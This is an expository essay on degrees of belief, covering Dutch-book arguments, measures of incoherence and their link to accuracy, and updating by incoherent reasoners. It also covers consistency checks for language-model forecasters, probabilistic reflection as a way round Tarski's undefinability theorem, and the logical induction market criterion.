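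A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms: no credence is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1.

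### The Dutch-book theorem

Suppose a person considers it fair to buy or sell a bet at a price equal to her credence times the amount it pays. A bookie can then sell the person in the example a bet that pays \$1 if it rains and another that pays \$1 if it doesn't, for \$0.60 each. She pays \$1.20 and collects \$1, so she loses \$0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.2, the bookie would buy the two bets from her instead.

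A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the person's own credences but together certain to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. A bookie can construct a Dutch book against any incoherent credences, a result called the Dutch-book theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets is a Dutch book against coherent credences. The converse holds because each fair bet has zero expected value by those credences, so the whole set does too, whereas a set certain to lose money would have a negative expected value.

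People with incoherent credences may never suffer the sure loss that the theorem describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can refuse to bet, and that they would be sure to gain if a bookie took the opposite side of each bet. Many philosophers therefore treat the sure loss as a sign that something is wrong with the credences, whether or not anyone exploits them.

### Why perfect coherence is out of reach

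Coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however complicated. A mathematician with credence 0.5 in an unproved conjecture is incoherent if the conjecture follows from logic alone, although her doubt seems reasonable. No procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. One way to relax the requirement is to ask only that credences become coherent in the limit, but they are still incoherent in the meantime.

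For simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", a procedure for checking coherence exists but may take too long. With 100 basic statements, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations of true and false. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) points out that checking coherence is NP-complete even for such statements, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. If $m$ credences are coherent, some probability distribution over at most $m+1$ of the combinations shows this, but finding that distribution can be hard. Specialised methods have still handled sets of thousands of probabilities.

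### How much a bookie can win

The exact Dutch book theorem doesn't distinguish between someone with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.51 in no rain and someone who is certain of both. The size of the sure loss does, but only if the stakes are limited. A bookie who sells the first person a \$1,000 bet on each outcome, instead of a \$1 bet on each, wins \$10 instead of \$0.01.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed dividing the loss by some measure of how much money is at stake, and then taking the largest ratio a bookie can achieve. De Bona and Finger describe three of their versions. Julia Staffel proposed limiting each stake separately, which amounts to dividing by the largest one. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the results are as follows:

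| The loss of \$0.20 divided by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most the person could lose on each bet, added up | \$1.20 | 0.167 |
| The most the bookie could lose on each bet, added up | \$0.80 | 0.25 |
| The total of the stakes | \$2 | 0.1 |
| The largest single stake | \$1 | 0.2 |

The second version can be infinite. If a person is certain both that it will rain and that it won't, she will pay \$1 for a \$1 bet on each, so the bookie risks nothing on either bet.

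The last two versions differ in how they treat several mistakes at once. Suppose the person also has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. The loss on four \$1 bets is \$0.40, which is still 0.1 per dollar staked but 0.4 when divided by the largest stake. When we divide by total stakes, only the worst mistake counts, because the bookie can put all the money there, so correcting a smaller mistake doesn't change the result. Staffel's version, which divides by the largest stake, is therefore better suited to measuring how incoherent someone is overall.

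Her original proposal allowed only stakes of exactly \$1, and De Bona and Finger proved that this misses some incoherent credences. For example, suppose someone has credence 0.7 in each of three statements but only 0.5 that at least two of them are true. The first three credences imply that the expected number of true statements is 2.1. But the fourth implies that it is at most 2, since there is a 0.5 chance of at most three true statements and a 0.5 chance of at most one. To exploit this, a bookie has to stake twice as much on "at least two" as on each statement. If the rule allows any stake up to \$1, he can sell the person a \$0.50 bet on each statement and buy a \$1 bet on "at least two" from them. The person then pays \$0.55 overall and gets back at most \$0.50.

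### Distance from coherence

A second approach measures how far the credences are from the nearest coherent ones, without using bets. For 0.6 and 0.6, the credences must change by at least 0.2 in total. If we count only the larger of the two changes, the minimum is 0.1, which we get by moving to 0.5 and 0.5.

These are also the last two figures in the table, and De Bona and Finger show that they always match. When each stake is at most \$1, the sure loss equals the smallest total change that makes the credences coherent. When the stakes add up to \$1, it equals the smallest possible value of the largest single change.

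The loss can't be greater than the distance. Suppose some coherent credences differ from the person's own by $d$ in total. If those credences set the prices, the bets couldn't be a Dutch book, so she would at least break even in some outcome. Using her own credences instead makes each bet worse for her by at most its stake times the difference between the two credences. If each stake is at most \$1, she loses at most $d$ in that outcome. If the stakes add up to \$1, she loses at most the largest single difference.

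The bookie can always win the full amount because of a result in linear programming, the study of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every such problem is paired with another, called its dual, that has the same best value. Finding the bookie's best stakes and finding the nearest coherent credences are duals of each other.

Sure loss therefore rises steadily with the distance from coherence. Any incoherence, however small, exposes a person to a Dutch book, but when stakes are limited, a small error can lead to only a small loss.

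Impossibility theorems also apply to measures of incoherence. De Bona and Finger prove that no measure can meet three natural requirements. The measure should be zero only for coherent credences, it should change continuously with the credences, and it should not depend on any credence that isn't part of a minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is an incoherent set of credences that becomes coherent if any member is removed.

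For example, suppose someone has credence 0.51 in rain with wind, 0.5 in rain without wind, and 0.8 in rain. The first two add up to more than 1, and either of them alone is compatible with the third, so the only minimal conflict is between the first two. If the third credence doesn't affect the measure, the measure must shrink to zero as the first credence falls from 0.51 to 0.5. But at 0.5 the first two credences imply that rain is certain, which contradicts the 0.8. De Bona and Finger keep the first two requirements and weaken the third. Total distance, for instance, does depend on the third credence, since it is 0.21 for all three credences but only 0.01 without the credence in rain.

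### Incoherence as lost accuracy

Incoherence also makes credences less accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whatever the weather. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, so switching to them is certain to reduce the error by 0.02, which is also the squared distance between the two pairs, $0.1^2 + 0.1^2$.

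To see that these two numbers always agree, treat a set of credences as a point $c$, and each possible outcome as a point $w$ whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of the outcomes. Let $y$ be the coherent point nearest to $c$. The angle at $y$ between $c$ and any outcome $w$ is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from $y$ towards $w$ would lead to a coherent point nearer to $c$. Therefore

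$$|c-w|^2 \ge |c-y|^2 + |y-w|^2,$$

and switching from $c$ to $y$ lowers the Brier score by at least $|c-y|^2$ in every outcome.

No other credences guarantee a larger improvement. If the outcomes occur with the probabilities given by $y$, switching to $y$ lowers the score by exactly $|c-y|^2$ on average, and switching to anything else lowers it by less. A similar equality holds for other strictly proper scoring rules (those under which coherent people always expect their own credences to score best) if we measure distance in a way that matches the rule. A person's incoherence then equals the largest improvement in accuracy that she could guarantee by changing her credences.

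### Is it better to be less incoherent?

In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that people who can't be perfectly coherent should still try to get closer. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, summarises Staffel's thesis as the claim that more rational people enjoy more of the benefits of rationality. If the benefits came only with perfect coherence, there would be little reason for partial improvement.

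The main support for this is De Bona and Staffel's result that if a person moves her credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones, she becomes more accurate in every possible outcome and reduces the loss a bookie can guarantee. For example, suppose she has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 halves the sure loss on \$1 bets, from \$0.20 to \$0.10. It also reduces her Brier score from 0.52 to 0.505, which is three quarters of the reduction she would get by going all the way.

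However, this covers only one way of becoming less incoherent. Someone who switched from credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain to 0.9 and 0.2 would be closer to coherence, but if it stayed dry they would be much less accurate, with a Brier score of 1.45.

Guaranteed gains in accuracy let us compare incoherent credences more generally. Someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 passes up a sure improvement of only 0.005, compared with 0.02 for someone with 0.6 and 0.6. To conclude that the first pair is better in some respect, we need the further principle that it is worse to pass up a larger sure gain. The mathematics doesn't establish this principle, but it is intuitive. Someone who turns down a free \$90 seems to make a worse choice than someone who turns down a free \$1, even if the first person ends up richer. In this example, though, the sure gains are tiny compared with the effect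 of the weather on accuracy, so even if the principle is true, it may not matter much which pair is less incoherent.

### Does a smaller sure loss mean better decisions?

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, and he has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in each, reduces his sure loss per dollar staked from 0.3 to zero, but it takes his credence in heads away from the known chance.

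Suppose Joshua must choose between two options. The first pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The second costs him 1 if it lands heads and pays 6 if it lands tails. Given the true chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If Joshua acts on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly picks the second option, but he switches to the first once that credence rises above 1/3. If he acts on his credence in tails, he picks the first option until that credence rises above 2/3, which it never does on the way to 0.5. So the move makes his credence in heads a worse guide to this choice and his credence in tails no better.

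Joshua should move to 0.2 and 0.8 instead, which also reduces the sure loss to zero. Staffel can accept this, because she doesn't offer general advice about how to become coherent. She says the best way depends on the person's evidence, including what they know about chances. But Konek's objection also applies to comparisons between people. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 allow a Dutch book, while 0.5 and 0.5 don't, yet the first pair is a better guide to betting on this coin.

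Konek's own solution measures practical value by how far a person's choices fall short of the best option available, averaged over many possible decisions between two options. He shows that this gives a strictly proper scoring rule. For any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are therefore certain to do better by this measure, as is also true for accuracy.

A small step is certain to improve both accuracy and decisions only if the scoring rule that measures accuracy is similar enough to the one that measures practical value. Konek proves that this similarity is also sufficient when the credences are in a statement and its negation. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and spherical scores, but those two aren't similar enough to each other. If one of them measures accuracy and the other measures practical value, no small step from credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is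 certain to improve both. Konek doesn't fully defend the similarity condition, so the argument that partial coherence brings both benefits remains conditional on it.

### Learning new evidence

Babic raises a different problem in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021). He finds the betting argument for approximate coherence compelling but doubts that less incoherent people are more rational in a sense that doesn't depend on betting. He argues that whether one person is more rational than another shouldn't depend on luck, so if Alice starts out less incoherent than Bob, and both respond properly to the same evidence, she shouldn't end up more incoherent than he is.

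Babic describes two people with incoherent credences about how biased a coin is. They toss it once and update by Bayes' rule, multiplying their credence in each possible bias by the probability of the observed result under that bias. Babic leaves out the usual final step of rescaling the credences to add up to 1, because that would erase the incoherence he wants to compare. He finds that the person who was less incoherent before the toss can become the more incoherent if the coin lands tails, but not if it lands heads.

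De Bona and Staffel reply that incoherent people should update differently. They propose that a plan for updating shouldn't increase the loss that a bookie can already guarantee. For coherent people this gives the standard rule, conditionalization, under which the credence in A after learning B is the old credence in "A and B" divided by the old credence in B.

They give an example of two people, Jane and Clara, who both have credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to the third, so a bookie can already guarantee a win of \$0.10 with stakes of at most \$1. If she learns B, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A, while Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both would then be coherent, but Jane's plan fits her earlier credences better, because both women considered "A and B" and "B but not A" equally likely.

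The betting test leads to the same conclusion. Jane's plan adds nothing to the \$0.10. Clara's plan lets a bookie sell her a \$1 bet on "A and B" for \$0.40 and buy it back for \$0.30 if she learns B. He can guarantee a win of \$0.36 by combining this with similar trades on the other statements.

This way of updating leads to coherent credences, so Babic's reversal can't occur. His example shows that unrescaled updating conflicts with approximate coherence, but not which of them to give up.

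### Consistency checks for language models

Incoherence is useful for testing forecasters because it can be detected before anyone knows the outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2024 paper by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, introduces such a test. Their system generates questions about future events, combines them into logically related sets, such as a question and its negation, and prompts a model for the probability of each. It then calculates how much a trader could win for certain by betting against the answers. One of the paper's examples is a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

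The trader's sure profit is closely related to lost accuracy. Suppose we measure accuracy by the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Replacing 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.5 then improves the total score by about 0.041 whatever happens, so a trader whom the market pays according to that improvement can guarantee a profit of that amount.

Paleka and colleagues also tested models on questions with known answers and found that the consistency measures correlated with the models' Brier scores. Consistency is therefore a useful early indicator of accuracy, but it can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes. A model that assigns 50% to every question and its negation passes the negation check perfectly, even though its forecasts contain no information about the events.

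## Probability in place of truth: weakening Tarski's undefinability theorem

People have credences about their own credences, as well as about things like rain and coin tosses, and here even coherence and accurate self-knowledge can conflict. This conflict is closely related to a theorem Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, that no language rich enough to express basic arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences.

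### The liar

Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula a code number, which turns statements about formulas into statements about numbers. Suppose some formula True(x) holds exactly when x is the number of a true sentence. Let D(x) be the formula "substituting the number x into formula number x does not give a true sentence", and let d be its number. Substituting d into formula number d gives D(d), so D(d) is true exactly when D(d) is not true. This is a contradiction, so True(x) can't exist.

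D(d) is a formal version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". The same construction works for any property that the language can express, giving a sentence that is true exactly when it has the property. This general result is called the diagonal lemma.

One common response to Tarski's theorem is to use a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth only for the languages below it. Another is to accept that some sentences, including the liar, are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that, under the second response, a language can't express which of its sentences are undefined, and many harmless self-referential statements are undefined too.

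### A language that contains its own probabilities

The draft, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces truth with a function P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P. The work grew out of a question at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, about how an AI system could trust a successor that relies on the same mathematics.

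P must be coherent. For a language with "every" and "some", this means that P(φ) is the probability that φ holds in a model drawn at random from some distribution. A model is a complete interpretation of the language's symbols. Every model that can be drawn satisfies the axioms of a chosen theory, so the theory's theorems have probability 1.

Now think of P as the credences of a reasoner who should also be right about her own credences. An exact version of this requirement would be that, for all rational numbers a and b,

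$$\text{if } a \le P(\varphi) \le b, \text{ then } P(\text{“}a \le P(\varphi) \le b\text{”}) = 1.$$

No coherent P can meet this requirement. Christiano and colleagues make the inequalities strict:

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1.$$

The tolerance ε here is the reasoner's margin of error about her own credences. If her credence in φ is 0.3, the exact principle with a = b = 0.3 makes her certain that it is 0.3. For every positive ε, the strict principle makes her certain only that it is between 0.3 − ε and 0.3 + ε.

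### The probabilistic liar

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Formally, let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.3.

- If P(G) were below 0.3, the strict principle would make the reasoner certain that it is. She would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, she would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.

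The only remaining possibility is P(G) = 0.3. In that case, she is certain only that P(G) is extremely close to 0.3, for example between 0.2999 and 0.30001. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3", she has credence 0.3 that the value is slightly below 0.3 and credence 0.7 that it isn't.

Including the endpoints brings the paradox back. If P(G) = 0.3, the exact principle makes her certain that P(G) is at least 0.3. She is then certain that G is false, so P(G) must be 0, which rules out 0.3, the last possible value. This argument uses only the lower endpoint. Including only the upper endpoint causes the same problem for a sentence H that is true exactly when P(H) ≤ 0.3, because any value up to 0.3 forces P(H) to be 1 and any higher value forces it to be 0.

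The strict principle also limits the mistakes she can make. If she gives the statement "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" any positive probability, then the statement is true. If P(φ) were above b, for instance, she would be certain of that and would give the statement probability 0.

### Why such probabilities exist

The sentence G shows how the existence proof works. Let x be a candidate value for P(G), and suppose someone is certain of everything that the strict principle implies about x. If x is below 0.3, her credence in G must be 1, and if x is above 0.3, it must be 0. If x is exactly 0.3, she can have any credence in G from 0 to 1. The graph of permitted credences is therefore a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. A value x is consistent if it is itself a permitted credence, which happens where the graph meets the diagonal. They meet on the vertical drop,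 so 0.3 is consistent. Under the exact principle, only the credence 0 is permitted at x = 0.3, so the graph has a gap in place of the vertical drop, and no value is consistent because the diagonal passes through the gap.

The full proof treats all sentences at once. Its candidates are all the coherent ways of assigning probabilities that give the axioms probability 1. For each candidate P, let f(P) be the set of candidates that give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever this is true of P. A solution is a P that belongs to its own set f(P). A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution if the following conditions hold:

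- The candidates form a non-empty, compact set, and any mixture of two candidates is a candidate. This follows from the definition of coherence.
- No f(P) is empty. To find a member, take a suitable model of the theory and interpret the symbol P by the candidate's own values. All the required statements hold in this model, so the function that gives 1 to whatever holds there, and 0 to everything else, belongs to f(P).
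- Any mixture of two members of f(P) is in f(P). If both give a statement probability 1, so does the mixture.
- Membership survives limits. Suppose that candidates $P_n$ approach P, and members $Q_n$ of $f(P_n)$ approach Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then $a < P_n(\varphi) < b$ for all large enough n. Those $Q_n$ give the corresponding statement probability 1, so Q does as well.

The last condition fails if the endpoints are included. The values 0.3 + 1/n approach 0.3, but none of them is at most 0.3.

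The proof gives no method for calculating P, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges.

### Trouble with "some number"

Replacing 0.3 with 1 gives a sentence K that is true exactly when P(K) < 1. If P(K) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore of K, so P(K) would be 1, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(K) = 1. The reasoner is then certain of K, so she is wrongly certain that P(K) is below 1.

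For each whole number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, she is also certain that P(K) is above 1 − 1/n. But if her theory includes the usual facts about real numbers, it proves that any number below 1 is below 1 − 1/n for some n. She is therefore certain that P(K) is below 1 − 1/n for some n, even though she is certain of each particular n that it isn't.

This means P badly violates the Gaifman condition, as Campbell-Moore (2015) points out in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. The condition requires that, as n grows, the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has a property approaches the probability that some number has it. Here the limit is 0, but the probability that some number has the property is 1.

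Her beliefs don't formally contradict each other, because deriving a contradiction would take infinitely many premises. But they can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They hold only in non-standard models, which also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In these models, P(K) is below 1 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* credits Benja Fallenstein with the general result that every P satisfying the strict principle draws only non-standard models.

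Theories of truth have a similar problem. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves that each of 0, 1, 2 and so on has the property, and also proves that not every number has it. Vann McGee showed in 1985 that a theory of truth is ω-inconsistent if it meets four conditions, which Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, sets out:

- Whenever the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true.
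- A sentence and its negation are never both true.
- If a conditional and its "if" part are true, so is its "then" part.
- If every instance of a general statement is true, so is the general statement.

The proof considers the list "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true" and so on, where γ is a sentence equivalent to "not everything on this list holds". Suppose everything on the list does hold. Each item from the second on states that the one before it is true, so by the fourth condition it is true that everything on the list holds. But by the first item γ is also true, and γ is equivalent to the negation of that claim. This breaks the second condition, so the theory proves that not everything on the list holds, and therefore proves γ. By the first condition, it can then prove each item on the list in turn.

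Yudkowsky (2013), in notes from a workshop that December, describes a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, called the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite sequence contains basic arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, then none of the theories has a standard model. The name fits the example of someone who must press a button eventually, but leaves it until tomorrow whenever she can prove that she will press it later. If she always trusts the next day's reasoning, she may put it off for ever while proving every day that the button will be pressed. That conclusion would be true only in a non-standard model, where she presses the button on a "day" after all the ordinary ones.

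### Is it a loophole?

MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which is a fair description of what it achieves for self-knowledge. A reasoner can't know all her credences exactly, but she can know them to within any positive ε, using ordinary logic and without excluding self-referential sentences from the language.

The result does not get around Tarski's theorem for truth itself. The existence theorem applies to any consistent theory, including one with false axioms, and P then assigns those axioms probability 1. Even if all the axioms are true, P assigns probability 1 to K, which is false when we interpret the symbol P as P itself. Christiano and colleagues also add a new symbol for P, rather than defining it by a formula of the original language, and prove that some function satisfies the principle. MIRI therefore overstates the result when it suggests that this may be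 the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning.

### Certainty about being certain

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) start from axioms instead of looking for a suitable function. Their basic system contains most of the usual laws of probability and a rule that whenever the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1.

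Adding the axiom that if P(φ) = 1, then "P(φ) = 1" also has probability 1 leads to a contradiction. Let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when P(λ) is not 1. The system proves that if P(λ) = 1, then λ is false, so this conditional has probability 1 by the rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. Suppose P(λ) = 1. By the new axiom, "P(λ) = 1" has probability 1, so "λ is false" does too, which contradicts P(λ) = 1. The system has therefore proved that P(λ) is not 1, which is equivalent to λ. The rule then gives P(λ) = 1, a contradiction.

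As Cieśliński and colleagues note, the new principle may still hold for every sentence, as long as it is not itself an axiom. This condition is needed because the rule makes the reasoner certain of every axiom.

The reasoner of Christiano and colleagues similarly obeys the strict principle but can't be certain that she does. Suppose she were certain that if P(K) < 1, then "P(K) < 1" has probability 1. If she also knew that K and "P(K) < 1" have the same probability, she would be certain that P(K) isn't below 1, and therefore that K is false, but her credence in K is 1. This limits the result's usefulness for the original question about successors, because an AI system of this kind couldn't be certain that a successor with the same credences obeys the principle.

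The basic system also becomes inconsistent if we add the principle that a person's credence in φ, given that her credence in φ is a, should be a. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered this principle uncontroversial. If P(λ) = 1, then λ is false, so the credence in λ given that P(λ) = 1 can't be 1. The principle can then hold only if "P(λ) = 1" has probability 0. This statement is the negation of λ, so λ has probability 1. The rule then gives "P(λ) = 1" probability 1, contradicting the probability of 0.

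The basic system is ω-consistent, since all its theorems can be true of the ordinary natural numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues also examine a stronger system that includes the Gaifman condition. This system is consistent, but McGee's argument shows that it is ω-inconsistent, which they consider almost as bad as a contradiction.

### Ranges instead of values

Campbell-Moore keeps a version of the Gaifman condition by giving up precise probabilities for some sentences. She argues that we can't simply ban self-reference, because it can arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, remarks that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was about itself.

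Campbell-Moore's theory extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which settles sentences in stages. It starts with sentences that don't mention truth, continues with sentences about the truth of those, and so on. The liar sentence is never settled. Her version also narrows down probabilities in stages, but some sentences keep a range of values, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

The self-knowledge principle then becomes "if it is true that P(φ) ≥ a, then P("P(φ) ≥ a") = 1". It includes the endpoint P(φ) = a and is still consistent, because it applies only once the statement about P(φ) has been settled as true. The drawback is close to MIRI's original complaint about undefined sentences, since a theory of this kind can leave a sentence like G without any single probability, whereas Christiano and colleagues give G the exact probability 0.3.

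### Probabilities that would define truth

Tarski's theorem also limits probabilities in languages that don't mention P. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of scientific reasoning that a machine could use and that assigns probabilities in a language rich enough for all of empirical science. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows how these aims conflict.

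A 1982 framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir adds empirical terms to the language of arithmetic. It requires every truth of arithmetic to have probability 1, the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true to be the sum of their probabilities, and the Gaifman condition to hold. The arithmetical sentences with probability 1 are then exactly the true ones. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities could be used to define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So no such formula exists, and no program can compute the probabilities.

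Requiring probability 1 only for what the axioms of arithmetic prove doesn't help. As long as the Gaifman condition holds, each arithmetical sentence still has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The simplest sentences have these probabilities because the axioms prove or refute them. If some number has a given property, the instance for that number has probability 1, and so does the claim that some number has the property. If no number has it, every instance has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the claim that some number has it. Repeating this step covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

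Dropping the Gaifman condition as well allows Mercier and colleagues to construct probabilities that a program can compute in the limit, meaning that its successive estimates for each sentence converge to the right value. But nothing indicates how close the current estimate is, so they consider such probabilities useless to finite reasoners.

They also prove that fully computable probabilities remain impossible. Given such probabilities, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of all accepted sentences above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program can find one by computing both probabilities ever more precisely until one is clearly positive. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent theory that contains the axioms of arithmetic and that a program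 can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The argument covers all coherent credences that give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1, including those of Christiano and colleagues. A computable reasoner's credences, including any about its own credences, can therefore be coherent and give every theorem probability 1 only in the limit.

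## Beliefs that no feasible bettor can exploit without bound: logical induction

Arithmetic either proves or disproves that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent reasoner who gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 must therefore be certain of the answer, and no program can compute such a reasoner's credences, as the last section showed. But a program can assign sensible credences to claims about digits it hasn't calculated. Theories of logical uncertainty are attempts to explain what makes such credences sensible.

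### Why no program can be certain of every theorem

The impossibility holds even if the credences need not be coherent. Suppose a program could compute credences that are 1 for every theorem of arithmetic and 0 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes. Then a second program, Q, could calculate any sentence's credence to within 1/4 and output yes if the calculated value is above 1/2, and no otherwise. Q would output yes for every theorem and no for every refutable sentence.

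The diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when Q answers no to it. If Q answers yes, arithmetic can prove that it does, because Q's steps can be written out as a proof. Arithmetic then refutes the sentence, so Q should have answered no. If Q answers no, arithmetic proves the sentence in the same way, so Q should have answered yes. Q therefore can't exist, as long as arithmetic is consistent. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable.

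Allowing small errors in the credences doesn't help, because the same argument applies if theorems need only have credence at least 1 − ε, and refutable sentences at most ε, for any ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2 the requirement is trivial, because a program can give every sentence credence 1/2. A useful weakening must instead let the program be wrong for a while.

### Coherence in the limit is too weak

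Suppose a program revises its credences every day. In 2012 Abram Demski described a method under which each sentence's credence converges and the limits are coherent. But a program's credences can be coherent in the limit and still be useless for predicting calculations that are too long to run. For example, the program could assign an arbitrary credence to a claim about a long calculation until it had finished the calculation, and then switch to 1 or 0.

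Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, added requirements that apply earlier. They consider lists of sentences for which a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. If arithmetic proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences on three such lists is true, then the sum of the day-n credences in those three sentences must approach 1 as n grows. The credence in a contradiction must also approach 0, and if each sentence on a list provably implies the next, the day-n credence in the nth sentence must converge.

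These conditions imply that if one list contains only theorems and the other two repeat a contradiction, the day-n credence in the nth theorem must approach 1, even if its proof is far too long to find by day n. But they don't cover statistical patterns, such as the apparent fact that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s.

### The betting criterion

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced such lists of conditions with a single one, based on a market with the following parts:

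- Prices: each day, a program sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for a share in every sentence. A share is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a credence.
- Theorems: a list of proved theorems grows from day to day. On day n it might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- Traders: a trader is a program that has time polynomial in n to write its order for day n. The order can depend on the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a sudden jump in the number of shares.

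For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices are \$0.50 and \$0.60, it buys 0.1 shares of the cheaper sentence and sells 0.1 shares of the more expensive one. The two shares are always worth the same, so it gains one cent.

Many sentences are undecidable, so some shares may never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes all the theorems listed so far true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at \$0.20 and ten shares of B at \$0.30. Once the list includes "A or B", the trader's holdings are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world, a gain of at least \$5, even if A and B are both undecidable.

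A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. More precisely, its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at \$0.50 forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked \$4.50 before then, and it would be \$500 ahead by day 1,000.

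The logical induction criterion states that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A program whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Logical induction relaxes the ban on Dutch books in three ways. In the classical setting, a bettor can win by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Here the bettors can use only feasible computations. The reasoner may also lose money to each bettor, as long as the total loss is finite whenever the bettor's own risk is finite. The reasoner's prices may also be incoherent on any given day, provided that no bettor can keep profiting from it.

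### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion for any computable list of theorems. Their algorithm combines all the traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader can't make money.

The algorithm lists the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, its order for that day is zero. The algorithm then makes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, scaling down that version's orders whenever they could lose more than b dollars in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough never to affect its orders.

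The combined trader adds up the orders of all these versions, with weight $2^{-k-b}$ for the version of trader k that has budget b. Trader k joins on day k, so the program has to deal with only finitely many traders on any one day. The most that the combined trader can lose, in dollars, is

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2.$$

If any single trader exploited the market, one of its versions would gain without limit while the others lost at most \$2 in total, so the combined trader would exploit the market too.

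The remaining task is to find each day's prices. One rule adjusts every price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy or sell at the current prices, keeping each price between \$0 and \$1. If the trader would buy 0.1 shares at \$0.60, the price rises to \$0.70. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

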